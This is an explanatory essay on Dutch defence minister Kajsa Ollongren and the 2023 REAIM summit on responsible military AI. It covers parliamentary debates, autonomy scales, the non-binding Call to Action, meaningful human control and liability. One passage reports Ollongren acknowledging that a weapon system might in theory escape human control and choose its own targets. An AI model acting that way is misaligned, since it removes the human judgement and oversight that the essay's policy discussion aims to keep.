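# Kajsa Ollongren on responsible military AI: the 2023 REAIM summit and after

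## How the Netherlands came to hold a summit on military AI

Kajsa Ollongren, a Dutch politician and diplomat, was Minister of Defence from January 2022 to July 2024. She became the EU's Special Representative for Human Rights in June 2025 and has been Secretary-General of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, since September 2026. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Dutch ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs held the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. As defence minister, Ollongren argued that the armed forces had to invest in new technology such as AI, and that people had to keep control of the weapons that used it. Much of the Dutch debate before the summit was about how a government can do both.

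### What armed forces used AI for

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. A week before the summit, AFP reported in *Killer AI?* (2023) that armed forces already used it for reconnaissance, surveillance and situational analysis, but that fully independent weapons were still a distant prospect.

Military AI ranges from maintenance software to weapons. In logistics, software estimates when a ship part will wear out, so that the crew can replace it before it fails. An intelligence analyst with hours of drone video can use an image-recognition program to pick out the vehicles. In decision support, a program analyses the terrain and proposes routes for a helicopter mission, and a commander chooses one. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) includes the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone with rotors that navigates by itself, among partly autonomous weapons. The report is by two bodies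 that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, a committee on public international law.

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It is one case of military AI among many, and it need not contain much AI. In an October 2022 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Ollongren gave the example of a sea mine, which she said does not think but acts without any human involvement, according to the verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022).

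AIV and CAVV sort weapons by a scale that comes from the researchers Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

1. A person finds the target, selects it and starts the attack.
2. The system proposes several targets and a person picks one.
3. The system selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks, while a person watches and can call the attack off.
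5. The system selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human part.

AIV and CAVV call only the fifth level fully autonomous. Their definition of an autonomous weapon requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch, while the looser definition above also covers the fourth level. The government and its advisers also classified actual weapons differently. AIV and CAVV class the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that a crew flies remotely, as semi-autonomous. Ollongren told parliament that it was neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous, because people steer it.

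### From a motion on weapons of mass destruction to a conference on AI

The summit goes back to a parliamentary motion that mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons. On 24 April 2019, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues warned in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (2019) that new technology was producing cheap, easily made weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover. They called on the government to push, in a "practical and realistic" way, for a treaty or other binding international rules on these potential weapons of mass destruction. The motion's text does not explicitly condemn autonomous weapons, although AIV and CAVV later said it did.

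The government's first response was unenthusiastic. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), a letter from September of that year, Foreign Minister Stef Blok wrote that existing international law was enough for the time being. He thought new technologies were too diverse for one treaty and that extra rules might hamper useful civilian applications. He did promise an international conference, but on standards for the commercial drone industry. In March 2021 Koopmans was still asking what the government meant to do about the motion, in written questions recorded in Koopmans and Blok's *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021).

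That autumn a later foreign minister, Ben Knapen, proposed a conference on military AI in another *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) to the Tweede Kamer. He chose AI because it was widely seen as one of the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. He intended the conference as a concrete step towards international agreements based on existing law. He also wanted to preserve the West's technological lead and a level playing field for Dutch companies. He left the final decision on the conference's goals to the next cabinet, and Ollongren inherited the plan when she joined that cabinet three months later.

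On 3 December 2021, AIV and CAVV published *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the government had requested as an update to advice from 2015. Its summary lists ten recommendations covering regulation and investment. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. AIV and CAVV argued that a fully autonomous weapon cannot apply those rules by itself, so the Netherlands should seek an explicit ban. They also recommended investing in partly autonomous weapons, which they said the armed forces needed, provided that people kept "meaningful human control". This requires whoever decides to use the weapon to understand it and the situation well enough to make an informed choice.

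Ollongren and Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra answered jointly. Four of their letters to the Tweede Kamer, dated 17 June 2022, 8 July 2022, 26 January 2023 and 23 June 2023, have the same title, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. The letters give the government's position and don't show which sentences were Ollongren's.

In their June 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers accepted most of the advice, including the call for a ban, and explained the state of the talks at the United Nations. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE LAWS), which meets a few times a year. The group's main product was a set of eleven guiding principles. The states did not agree on what an autonomous weapon is or whether a ban was necessary,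 and because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of them can block a result.

### The debate of 5 October 2022

Two committees of the Tweede Kamer debated the government's plans with both ministers four months before the summit. Only four members attended. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party and Salima Belhaj of D66, Ollongren's own party, wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. They asked the ministers to use the conference to start work on one with willing countries, outside the CCW if necessary. Boswijk, a Christian Democrat, and Valstar of the conservative-liberal VVD would accept new rules only together with NATO allies. Valstar also insisted on verification that would bind possible opponents.

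Ollongren reasoned that because science and technology advance "whether we want it or not", the Netherlands had to know what assertive and sometimes aggressive states could do with them. She told Van Dijk that the country need not want to apply everything that became possible, but had to understand it and be able to defend itself.

That is a reasonable case for research. She justified having partly autonomous weapons by arguing that a hypersonic missile arrives faster than a person can act, so only a partly autonomous system can stop it. This argument is persuasive for air defence, but it does not apply to a weapon that searches for targets on the ground, because the attacker can usually choose when to strike. Her other examples were less contentious, and included clearing sea mines, logistics robots, and surgical robots that could help wounded soldiers.

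Ollongren acknowledged that hackers could turn a system to other ends, that it could break down, and that in theory it might escape human control and choose its own targets. She said the technology for this last danger did not yet exist, but people were working on it. Human control therefore had to be the starting point from research and development onwards. The ministry had to test any new weapon against international law before approving it for use, and soldiers needed training to work with it.

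Ollongren also said that the Netherlands had practically no weapons that met the definition of an autonomous system. She mentioned the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships at close range. Its operators decide where to point it and whether it may react automatically, and they can stop it, which puts it on the fourth level of the scale. Her statement is true under AIV and CAVV's narrow definition but doubtful under the looser one, and she acknowledged at the time that definitions were a difficulty.

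Belhaj objected that operators can change the settings of a partly autonomous weapon until it comes very close to a fully autonomous one. She asked the government to report the use of such weapons in its "Article 100 letters", which inform parliament about military missions abroad. Ollongren promised only to look into it, but the January 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer contains a firmer commitment that whenever the government decides to deploy such a system on one of these missions, its Article 100 letter will cover it.

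Ollongren described a similar gradation for loitering munitions, weapons that stay above an area until they attack a particular target or refrain. She reported that her ministry's legal committee had distinguished three types: those that attack only on a person's order, those that select and attack targets by pre-programmed parameters but allow a person to intervene, and those that do so without that possibility. The committee had fewer legal and ethical objections to the first type, and Ollongren said the ministry could take that into account.

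On whether all this called for a treaty, she referred Van Dijk to Hoekstra's answer and said that she fully agreed with it.

### Why a separate forum, and why no treaty

Hoekstra answered that a ban belonged in the CCW, despite the difficult negotiations there, because states would eventually have to agree in that forum. He thought a ban made sense only if nearly everyone signed up and others could check compliance. He told the Tweede Kamer that the conference would not come anywhere near solving the problem, but would signal that the Netherlands cared about the subject and perhaps lead to some next steps.

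The government's main other reason for holding the summit was that the mandate of GGE LAWS covers only autonomous weapons. AI can influence a decision to use force long before anyone fires, for instance through software that analyses data and ranks options. In their July 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Ollongren and Hoekstra therefore defined the subject as AI in military operations, including the preparation and decision-making that lead up to the use of force. They also wanted companies, universities and civil society organisations to take part, since most AI development happens in the civilian sector.

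The wide subject was also politically convenient. The ministers ruled out any decision on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, so the conference could go ahead without competing with the UN talks or getting stuck on their hardest question. The wide subject also suited a project run jointly by two ministries. Ollongren and Hoekstra wrote that their cooperation would guarantee a balance between addressing the risks and recognising the need for AI and its benefits to the armed forces, and they linked the conference to the Ministry of Defence's innovation plans.

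Their letter of 26 January 2023 divided the summit's aims in the same way. The summit was to clarify why military AI was necessary and what it could make possible, and to start work on widely shared frameworks and safeguards for humanitarian law. The risks they listed were unpredictable systems, a lack of human control and the escalation of violence. They called the summit a first step and hoped it would end with an international declaration.

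A declaration is much less than the binding rules that Koopmans and colleagues had asked for. The government held that support had to come first. Officials wrote in an internal memo of April 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), that binding agreements on military AI only make sense if enough countries back them. Belhaj had already argued against this in October, saying that the CCW had failed after years of opportunity and that a group of willing states could set a norm and then draw others in, as had happened with cluster munitions. Boswijk replied by citing the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed because one party did not keep to it.

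Both precedents are real, and which one fits depends on how much a country loses by giving up a weapon that its opponents keep. For AI in air defence, that could be a lot. The government's decision to treat the Koopmans motion as carried out is harder to defend. The memo's title refers to "completing" the motion, and the ministers told the Tweede Kamer in June 2023 that REAIM had carried it out. The motion asked the government only to drive efforts towards binding rules, not to deliver them, so a first step arguably counts, but no negotiation on such rules had begun at the summit.

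### Two days in The Hague

The summit took place at the World Forum, a conference centre, and South Korea's foreign minister co-hosted it. According to the ministers' June 2023 letter, about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, and 80 countries sent national delegations. A week before the summit, AFP had reported that around 50 countries were expected.

*About REAIM 2023*, published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists three themes for the programme: the technology itself, under the heading "Mythbusting AI"; what responsible use means in practice, including its benefits and weak points; and which rules and other instruments could govern it. A fictional film scenario introduced the panel discussions and gave the audience concrete dilemmas to debate. Outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 smaller sessions, on subjects from biased data to AI in nuclear command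 and control. The sessions also covered autonomous weapons, as Van Dijk and Belhaj had wanted, but did not begin work on a treaty. Companies demonstrated products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". The government had announced in January 2023 that the second day was reserved for talks between government representatives.

The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, AFP reported, but invited China as a key player in AI. Inviting Russia would have been hard to defend, but without it the summit lacked an advantage that Ollongren and Hoekstra had claimed for the CCW in June 2022, that all the relevant players sat there. Hoekstra told reporters before the summit that AI was already in use in Russia's war against Ukraine, yet Russia had no part in the non-binding Call to Action that governments agreed on at the end of the second day.

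## What Ollongren said at the February 2023 summit

Ollongren's only published words from the summit are a six-sentence statement in the press release in which the Government of the Netherlands announced the Call to Action on 16 February 2023. She also spoke at the closing session, but there is no known transcript, only a one-sentence paraphrase. The government published three speeches by Hoekstra, so his arguments are easily attributed to her by mistake.

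### Where Ollongren was on the two days

According to a January announcement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), both ministers were due to host the opening plenary. But NATO's defence ministers met in Brussels on 14 and 15 February. Ollongren was there on at least the first day, when she met Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Defence Minister meets his American and Dutch counterparts before Ramstein* (2023).

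She probably stayed for the second day, 15 February. In a letter of 3 February (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2023), she wrote that she would stress the need for more European industrial capacity for munitions, and weapons stocks were on the agenda for the 15th. NATO (2023) scheduled that day's session for 9.30, a group photograph for noon and a signing ceremony for 12.30. She reported on both days in another letter to the Tweede Kamer (*Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2023), but did not mention who represented the Netherlands.

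The Hague is about two hours from Brussels by car, so she could have arrived for the afternoon. Hoekstra probably opened the summit without her, although no source states this outright. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, named only him as opening the summit, and he is the only speaker quoted in AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023). When the two ministers described the summit to the Tweede Kamer in June, they mentioned an opening speech by the foreign minister but none by the defence minister.

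In the same letter, the ministers wrote that Ollongren, at the closing plenary on 16 February, endorsed the positive result of the widely supported Call to Action and stressed the importance of AI for an effective and relevant defence organisation. The Dutch word for "effective" here, *slagkrachtig*, literally refers to striking power. Nothing in the paraphrase concerns human control or the law. The government put recordings of the plenary sessions on YouTube, where readers can check her exact words. She does not appear in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023). A later defence minister's speech at the third summit is better documented, because the government published the English text as Brekelmans (2026), *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*.

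### The statement of 16 February

Ollongren began by calling AI crucial to the armed forces of the future. She did not argue for this in the statement, but she and Hoekstra had made the same point in their letter of January 2023 and added that the war in Ukraine made it clearer. An army that cannot process the data from its own sensors will almost certainly be at a disadvantage. But an army may need software for maintenance and data analysis without needing weapons that select their own targets, and Ollongren did not say which uses she had in mind.

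She then said that AI would make operational and logistical processes simpler and more efficient if the right frameworks and legislation were in place. That condition matters a great deal for operations, where a "simpler" process may be one in which fewer people examine a decision. A program that predicts when a part will wear out saves work whatever the law is, so the condition hardly matters for logistics. She did not specify the frameworks or the legislation. No treaty on military AI existed in February 2023, and governments did not create one at the summit. The Dutch ministry of defence had to test new weapons against international law, but it is less clear that such a test would cover a program that only analyses data and ranks options.

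She then said, this time without any condition, that AI "enables us to take faster, better-informed decisions". She said the armed forces protect their own troops this way and can also limit harm and casualties as far as possible. This argument is the most important one in the statement, but it is also the weakest.

Finally, she promised to work on responsible use with partners in the EU and NATO, and with NGOs, think tanks, educational and research institutions and businesses. She called this an investment in "our freedom". Such cooperation is useful because companies know how their software works, researchers can test it, and NGOs collect evidence of harm to civilians. But these groups often want different things, and consulting them does not settle who may decide to stop using a system that performs badly. She mentioned neither the United Nations nor countries outside the Western alliances,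 although the government counted China's support for the Call to Action among the summit's main results.

Ollongren did not mention a specific risk or human control in the statement, though she had raised both in parliament four months earlier. Quotations in press releases are short, so the omission is not evidence that she had changed her mind, but it does make the statement one-sided. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), an Opinio Juris contribution by scholars from one of the summit's panels, describes how advocates of "responsible AI" often present unprecedented opportunities while recognising the challenges and risks. Ollongren presented the opportunities but left readers to infer the risks from the words "responsible" and "right frameworks".

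### From faster decisions to fewer casualties

The summit's film scenario gives a reason to doubt that faster decisions lead to fewer casualties. The film was about AI that analyses data and supports intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In a clip in the wrap-up video, one character says there is "a fair chance of data bias", and another confirms it.

Data bias means that the examples a system learned from differ systematically from what it encounters in use. A program that learned to recognise military trucks from images of one country might mistake farm vehicles for military ones in another. Unlike a tired analyst, it would repeat the mistake with every vehicle of that kind.

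An invented example shows how much biased data can matter. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are rocket launchers. A program flags nine of the ten launchers and also flags 5 per cent of the 990 other vehicles, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 flagged vehicles, about 15 per cent, are launchers. If biased data double the rate of false alarms to 10 per cent, the program flags 108 vehicles, and only about 8 per cent of them are launchers. These shares are so low because launchers are rare in the area, as military targets among civilian traffic usually are.

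The program is still useful, because someone can examine 59 or 108 vehicles instead of 1,000 and spend more time on each. But a commander who attacked vehicles just because they were flagged would mostly hit the wrong ones, and faster than before.

Whether speed saves lives therefore depends on how people use the time they gain. They have to know how often the program errs where they are using it, which requires tests under those conditions. They have to spend some of the saved time checking its output against information from another source, and they need enough training and authority to overrule it. Governments acknowledged part of this in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), which refers to the limits that time and capacity place on human oversight and calls for research and training on how far users rely on AI systems.

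General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, set a stricter standard in the wrap-up video, saying that the system must be reliable and trustworthy and that there must be no data bias. Having no data bias is too much to ask, if he meant it literally, because nobody has training data from future wars. Armed forces can measure the bias that remains and restrict the system to situations where it performs well.

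Waiting also carries risks. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in the same video that civilians constantly try to minimise risk, whereas in war "you have to take risks". A commander who checks every warning twice may lose soldiers to a launcher that the program had identified correctly. The two goals that Ollongren joined in one sentence can conflict here. Firing back at once may best protect the commander's own troops, but civilians near the suspected launcher are safer if the commander takes another minute to look.

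Even an accurate program might not reduce total casualties, because armed forces may use the time they save to attack more often. If AI cut civilian harm per attack by 30 per cent but doubled the number of attacks, total civilian harm would rise by 40 per cent.

In some cases speed plainly helps everyone on the defending side. At the opening, Hoekstra (2023) asked the audience to imagine a missile hitting an apartment building. He said AI could indicate within a split second where survivors might be, and could perhaps have intercepted the missile. Ollongren said only that the armed forces "can" limit casualties in this way, which is correct as a claim about what is possible, but a forecast would need the conditions she left out. The governments were more careful in the Call to Action. They recognised AI's "potential" to reduce the risk of harm to civilians, and warned that adopting it before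 enough research and testing had been done might cause inadvertent harm.

### Hoekstra's case for urgency

It was Hoekstra who argued that governments had to act before it was too late. At the ministerial round table on 16 February, Hoekstra (2023) compared the moment to 1995, when states adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had deployed them. He said that states had arguably been just in time then, and that governments were in time again to prevent AI "from spiralling out of control". In the opening speech he had contrasted this opportunity with the agreements on dum-dum bullets, chemical and biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, all of which came after the weapons themselves. At the closing session Hoekstra (2023) said that, with warfare technology, "for the first time in history we are ahead of the future", which cannot be right if the ban on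 blinding lasers was also in time.

Hoekstra had told reporters before the summit that AI was already in use in the war in Ukraine, but in his opening speech he said that AI "has not been unleashed on the battlefield". When he discussed Ukraine in that speech, he mentioned "new technology, including drones and cyberattacks" but did not name AI. Tim Sweijs, director of research at HCSS, said at the summit that AI's impact on war "is here, it is real", and that it came from adding AI to existing applications rather than from humanoid robots. The Government of the Netherlands had also said, in the introductory video on its summit page, that military organisations were increasingly adopting AI to analyse data and make decisions.

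"In time to prevent" and "already here" are compatible if they refer to different uses of AI. Analysis software was already in service, but AFP described AI that picks targets autonomously as "just over the horizon". States could still prohibit fully autonomous weapons before deployment, so 1995 is a fair precedent for those weapons. Governments were already late with the analysis software, and had to examine programs that their own armed forces were using, retrain the users and withdraw any programs that failed the tests.

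Hoekstra conceded some of this. He told the round table that AI is "no more than a code", neither good nor evil by nature, so the effort had to be very different from traditional arms control. At the closing he described it as much more about risk management. These concessions are sensible, but they remove most of the laser comparison's appeal, leaving only the advice to start early. A blinding laser is one device with one effect, so states could describe exactly what they were giving up. Nobody can do that for a technology used in everything from ship maintenance to targeting.

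The 1995 ban was also a poor precedent for the summit. It is a binding protocol to the CCW, the convention in which the Dutch government wanted to keep any decision on autonomous weapons. That makes it a better argument for the stalled UN negotiations than for a non-binding declaration in The Hague.

None of this can be documented as Ollongren's own argument. In the statement she did not mention lasers or Ukraine, or suggest that time was running out. She signed the January letter and so shared responsibility for the government's view that Ukraine had made the importance of AI clearer, but that is a reason to adopt AI rather than to regulate it quickly. She came closest in the October 2022 debate, when she argued that human control had to begin with research and development. That is also an argument for acting early, but it does not depend on AI being absent from the battlefield.

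Hoekstra, not Ollongren, said at the closing session that people must take responsibility at all times, including for decisions about life and death. Ollongren had taken a compatible position in parliament, but there is no evidence that she repeated it at the summit.

### What the governments agreed on

The Call to Action consists of a preamble and 25 points, in most of which the governments recognise, stress or welcome something. They said they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the implications of bringing AI into so many military applications. They affirmed that armed forces should collect and use data in line with international law, and that there should be quality controls from the early design phase onwards, including for training data. In principle, these measures address the problem in the film.

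They promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This commits them only to making an effort, and it concerns accountability more than control. A commander can be accountable for an attack even if software chose the target and the commander barely looked at it. The separate point on "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" is closer to control but does not define "appropriate".

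States were invited to build up knowledge of military AI through research, training and the exchange of good practices, and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. In June the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the defence ministry already had its own strategy for data science and AI, so the Netherlands had little left to do on the second request. But they promised to keep working on a policy for algorithms and to fund regional workshops to train officials from other countries.

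The Call to Action sets no deadline, does not require states to report, and has no procedure for checking whether they have done anything. It does not contain the words "weapon" or "autonomous". Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called it "modest" and cited human rights experts and academics who pointed out that it was not legally binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones. At the summit, the United States presented its own political declaration with 12 guidelines, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials of high-consequence uses such as weapons. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* judged the American text more specific and ambitious, and noted that neither document refers to the other. It also reported that computer scientist Stuart Russell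 questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all.

The Call to Action's vagueness probably helped bring in more countries. China and the United States both endorsed it, and it is hard to imagine China endorsing guidelines written in Washington. This was a small but real result for a government that thought broad support had to come before binding rules. Endorsing the text required almost nothing of a state, so the number of endorsers is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty.

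Accounts differ on how many countries endorsed the call to action. At the closing session Hoekstra spoke of more than 60, and DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gave 60. Just Security counted 57 a month later. In April the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken wrote of more than 50, as did the two ministers in June, citing the official list of endorsing countries. "More than 50" is the safest figure. Russia was not among the endorsers. The organisers had not invited it, and Just Security names it as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not endorse the text. Support had changed by the 2026 summit, when neither the United States nor China was among the 45 endorsing countries listed in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

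India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit in The Hague but did not endorse the Call to Action. Austria did not endorse it either. Their reasons may have differed, but South Africa and Austria were among the states that wanted a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico had jointly proposed elements for new rules at the GGE LAWS in 2021.

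## Human judgement, banned weapons and the call for a moratorium

On 20 February 2023, four days after the summit, Hammelburg, a member of parliament for Ollongren's party D66, sent her and Hoekstra seven written questions. He asked, among other things, why the summit had not produced a commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers replied on 11 April. Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren's *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023) records the exchange. Like the ministers' joint letters, the answers give the government's position.

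### The seven answers

Hammelburg first asked whether the ministers knew that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on 6 February for international limits on lethal autonomous weapons. They answered "yes". He then asked whether they agreed that killer drones or drone swarms without human direction and proper legal and ethical frameworks were an enormous threat to Dutch and European security. They didn't say whether they agreed, but replied that weapons with autonomous features were indispensable to a well-equipped force, that they also carried risks, and that their use always had to comply with international law.

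He then asked whether it was worrying that there were still no concrete international agreements. The ministers agreed that the technology was developing fast and that agreements were desirable. They still saw opportunities in the GGE LAWS, and named REAIM as one way the Netherlands was working towards agreements. But they had ruled out any decision on autonomous weapons at the summit. These positions are compatible if the summit was only meant to build goodwill, but then it is weak evidence of work towards a ban.

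The fourth and fifth questions were about what the government had done to win support for meaningful human control and for the ban it had endorsed in June 2022. The ministers mentioned their efforts to build coalitions in the GGE LAWS, a statement signed by 70 countries, including the Netherlands, at the UN in 2022, and a regional conference in Costa Rica a week after REAIM. They had no results to report. The disagreements that had held up the UN talks in June 2022 remained, and states had not agreed on what meaningful human control requires.

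The ministers said the summit had not aimed for a ban because they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach that would contribute to stronger regulation in time. They saw only limited support for negotiations outside the CCW and doubted that a treaty without the military powers could work. Signing a statement is far easier than negotiating a treaty that the great powers reject, so their position isn't refuted by their own figures, which showed that more countries had signed the UN statement on autonomous weapons than the "nearly 60" that had joined the Call to Action. When Hammelburg asked whether they would speak out more forcefully for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, they referred him to their earlier answers.

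While waiting for these replies, Hammelburg took part in a committee debate with Ollongren on 9 March about an upcoming meeting of EU ministers. Most of the debate concerned ammunition for Ukraine and the standardisation of European weapons. According to the verbatim record of the Tweede Kamer, Ollongren did not mention the summit, AI or autonomous weapons, and nobody asked her about them. That day the defence committee also requested a letter on the summit's results, probably at a procedural meeting in the morning. The ministers replied in a letter of 23 June, and its passage on autonomous weapons largely repeats the April answers.

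### What the ban would cover

The Dutch position is that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with international law, and regulate all others so that the people who use them keep their capacity to judge.

Two hypothetical weapons illustrate the difference. The first is a drone swarm that hunts for enemy fighters while out of radio contact and keeps revising its own description of a fighter as it flies. States should ban it because the commander who launches it cannot know what it will attack an hour later, and so cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh the harm to civilians. The second is a gun that protects an ammunition depot by firing only at small objects flying towards the depot within one kilometre. An officer switches it on during a drone raid and off when a rescue helicopter approaches. States should permit and regulate this gun because,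 although it picks its own targets, a person has judged that anything it can fire at is almost certainly an attacking drone.

Most real weapons are harder to classify as lawful or unlawful. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town where families shelter beside the tanks. A ban on only those weapons that are unlawful everywhere would not cover this drone. It would cover the few weapons that humanitarian law arguably forbids already, because nobody can direct them at a military target. The ban would mostly spell out existing law, which is also how the ministers described their aim.

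D66 had wanted more than that. Ollongren and Hoekstra accepted their advisers' call for a ban in a June 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, but they based the ban on legality instead of degree of autonomy. They worried that a broad definition might outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence system, and that a narrow one would have little effect. There is a good argument for their test, since the danger to civilians depends on where and how an armed force uses a weapon as much as on how autonomous it is. But each state reviews its own weapons, and a state that wants a weapon will tend to find a lawful use for it. The ministers also wanted to keep the right to research fully autonomous weapons that opponents might use, even unlawful ones.

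The difference had already surfaced on 22 December 2022, when Van Dijk and Hammelburg proposed a motion for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, outside the CCW if necessary. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*, Hoekstra advised parliament to reject it because he considered a ban on "all" autonomous weapons unwise and, for the time being, unachievable. The motion covered only fully autonomous weapons. Ollongren did not speak in the exchange.

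### Judgement without approving every shot

Humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. In their June 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers therefore treated human control as a means of preserving human judgement. They gave the example of judging whether a person or object has special protection under the law, as a hospital does.

Approving every shot is one way to exercise judgement, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The officer at the depot decides when, where and against what the gun may fire without approving each shot. An analyst who approves every attack on a list of targets, with ten seconds for each, may not be exercising judgement over any of them.

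The ministers accepted several criteria from AIV and CAVV as good starting points, including the type of target, the area, how long the weapon operates and how well people can work with it. The control needed would depend on the situation, since a ship facing a missile on the open sea needs different limits from troops in a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. They therefore declined to adopt a definition of meaningful human control. This is sensible up to a point, but it leaves parliament without a minimum standard to hold a minister to. Belhaj had complained in the October 2022 debate in the Tweede Kamer that the practice still looked like guesswork.

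The government's language has also varied. In *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, Boswijk (2026) described the Dutch position as keeping humans "in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, which would rule out the Goalkeeper's automatic mode, so he was probably using it loosely.

### TNO's procedure and the refugees at the gate

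TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, tried to turn the requirement into a procedure. In a position paper that the summit's organisers had invited, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, placed responsibility at four levels: governance, design, configuration for a mission, and operation. A team of legal experts, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and NGOs, all with a mandate to decide, examines one system in one context:

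1. The team assesses how the system could cause unintended harm.
2. It writes down the goals of the mission and the values at stake.
3. It decides whether the system needs a "harm model", which can be anything from a few fixed rules to a mathematical representation of those values.
4. It tests the system in a large number of situations, for instance by simulation, and judges whether people have meaningful control.
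5. If they do, the armed forces may use the system for that mission, and the team checks it again periodically.

Fixed rules may be enough for the Goalkeeper. For attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, the paper allows a "human-before-the-loop", in which people make the moral choices in advance and the machine applies them.

The paper's example is a UN base in a country in civil war. Villagers are fleeing towards it while dozens of drones armed with grenades approach. The commander, guided by images from her own drone, fires only at attackers that are not above the refugees. Then she loses the images. She can fire without them, cease fire, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The system still receives her drone's data and is designed not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic. Nobody approves the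 individual shots after that, but she has compared the risks and relied on limits that other people built in and tested.

The decision then depends heavily on the harm model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ceasing fire would injure four soldiers and no refugees, while automatic fire would injure one of each. If the model counts all injuries equally, automatic fire is better, with a harm score of two against four. If it counts an injured refugee as five times as bad as an injured soldier, automatic fire scores six and ceasing fire, still at four, is better. Somebody has to choose that weight before the mission. Elands and colleagues give the legislator the task of making such values explicit, and acknowledge that armed forces currently specify only constraints such as rules of engagement.

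They also require the human operator to take over whenever the model does not cover the situation. This is hard in their own scenario, because the commander no longer has the images she would need and may not notice that the model no longer fits the situation. At the end of the scenario, insurgents gather rocket artillery in the village, and she has to consider sending her drone there, although the automatic system depends on that drone. The paper leaves that decision open.

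Elands and colleagues also acknowledged that no institution existed to check whether a team represented everyone it should, and that complex systems in complex situations still needed substantial research. At the time of the summit, TNO could offer a fairly settled method for systems like the Goalkeeper and a research programme for more complex ones.

### Who answers for an error

A machine cannot be liable. In its June 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government explained that a state can be liable under international law for unlawful acts by the weapons it uses. Under national law, people and companies involved at any stage of a weapon's life can face prosecution or civil claims. The International Criminal Court can try international crimes when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so.

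Suppose the gun at the depot hits the rescue helicopter. If the officer forgot to switch it off, the officer can be held responsible. If the officer took every reasonable precaution and the software misread the radar because of a flaw that testing had missed, perhaps nobody committed a crime, and the state may deny that it broke the law. AIV and CAVV had suggested considering strict liability, which would make a state liable for the harm without proof of fault. The ministers replied that existing law contains no such rule and promised to explore the possibilities. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the GGE LAWS, under a Dutch chair, was still seeking consensus on liability, among other subjects, in December 2025.

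TNO's procedure would help investigators by documenting who decided what. But when a dozen people share a decision, each can blame the others. Unclear rules are also a problem for soldiers. Boswijk said he did not want a service member reprimanded because the code "wasn't clear".

### The open letter of 24 February

Eight days after the summit, nine civil-society organisations published an open letter, initiated by Oumaima Hajri, to the Dutch government. They included the peace organisation PAX, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). According to the summary in ECNL's *Open letter* (2023), they asked for a moratorium on developing military AI until the government had clear policies in effect and robust systems for managing the technology's impact on human rights. They also asked the government to promote international laws on military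 AI, narrow the exemptions for military and national security purposes in the EU's proposed AI Act, and consult affected communities.

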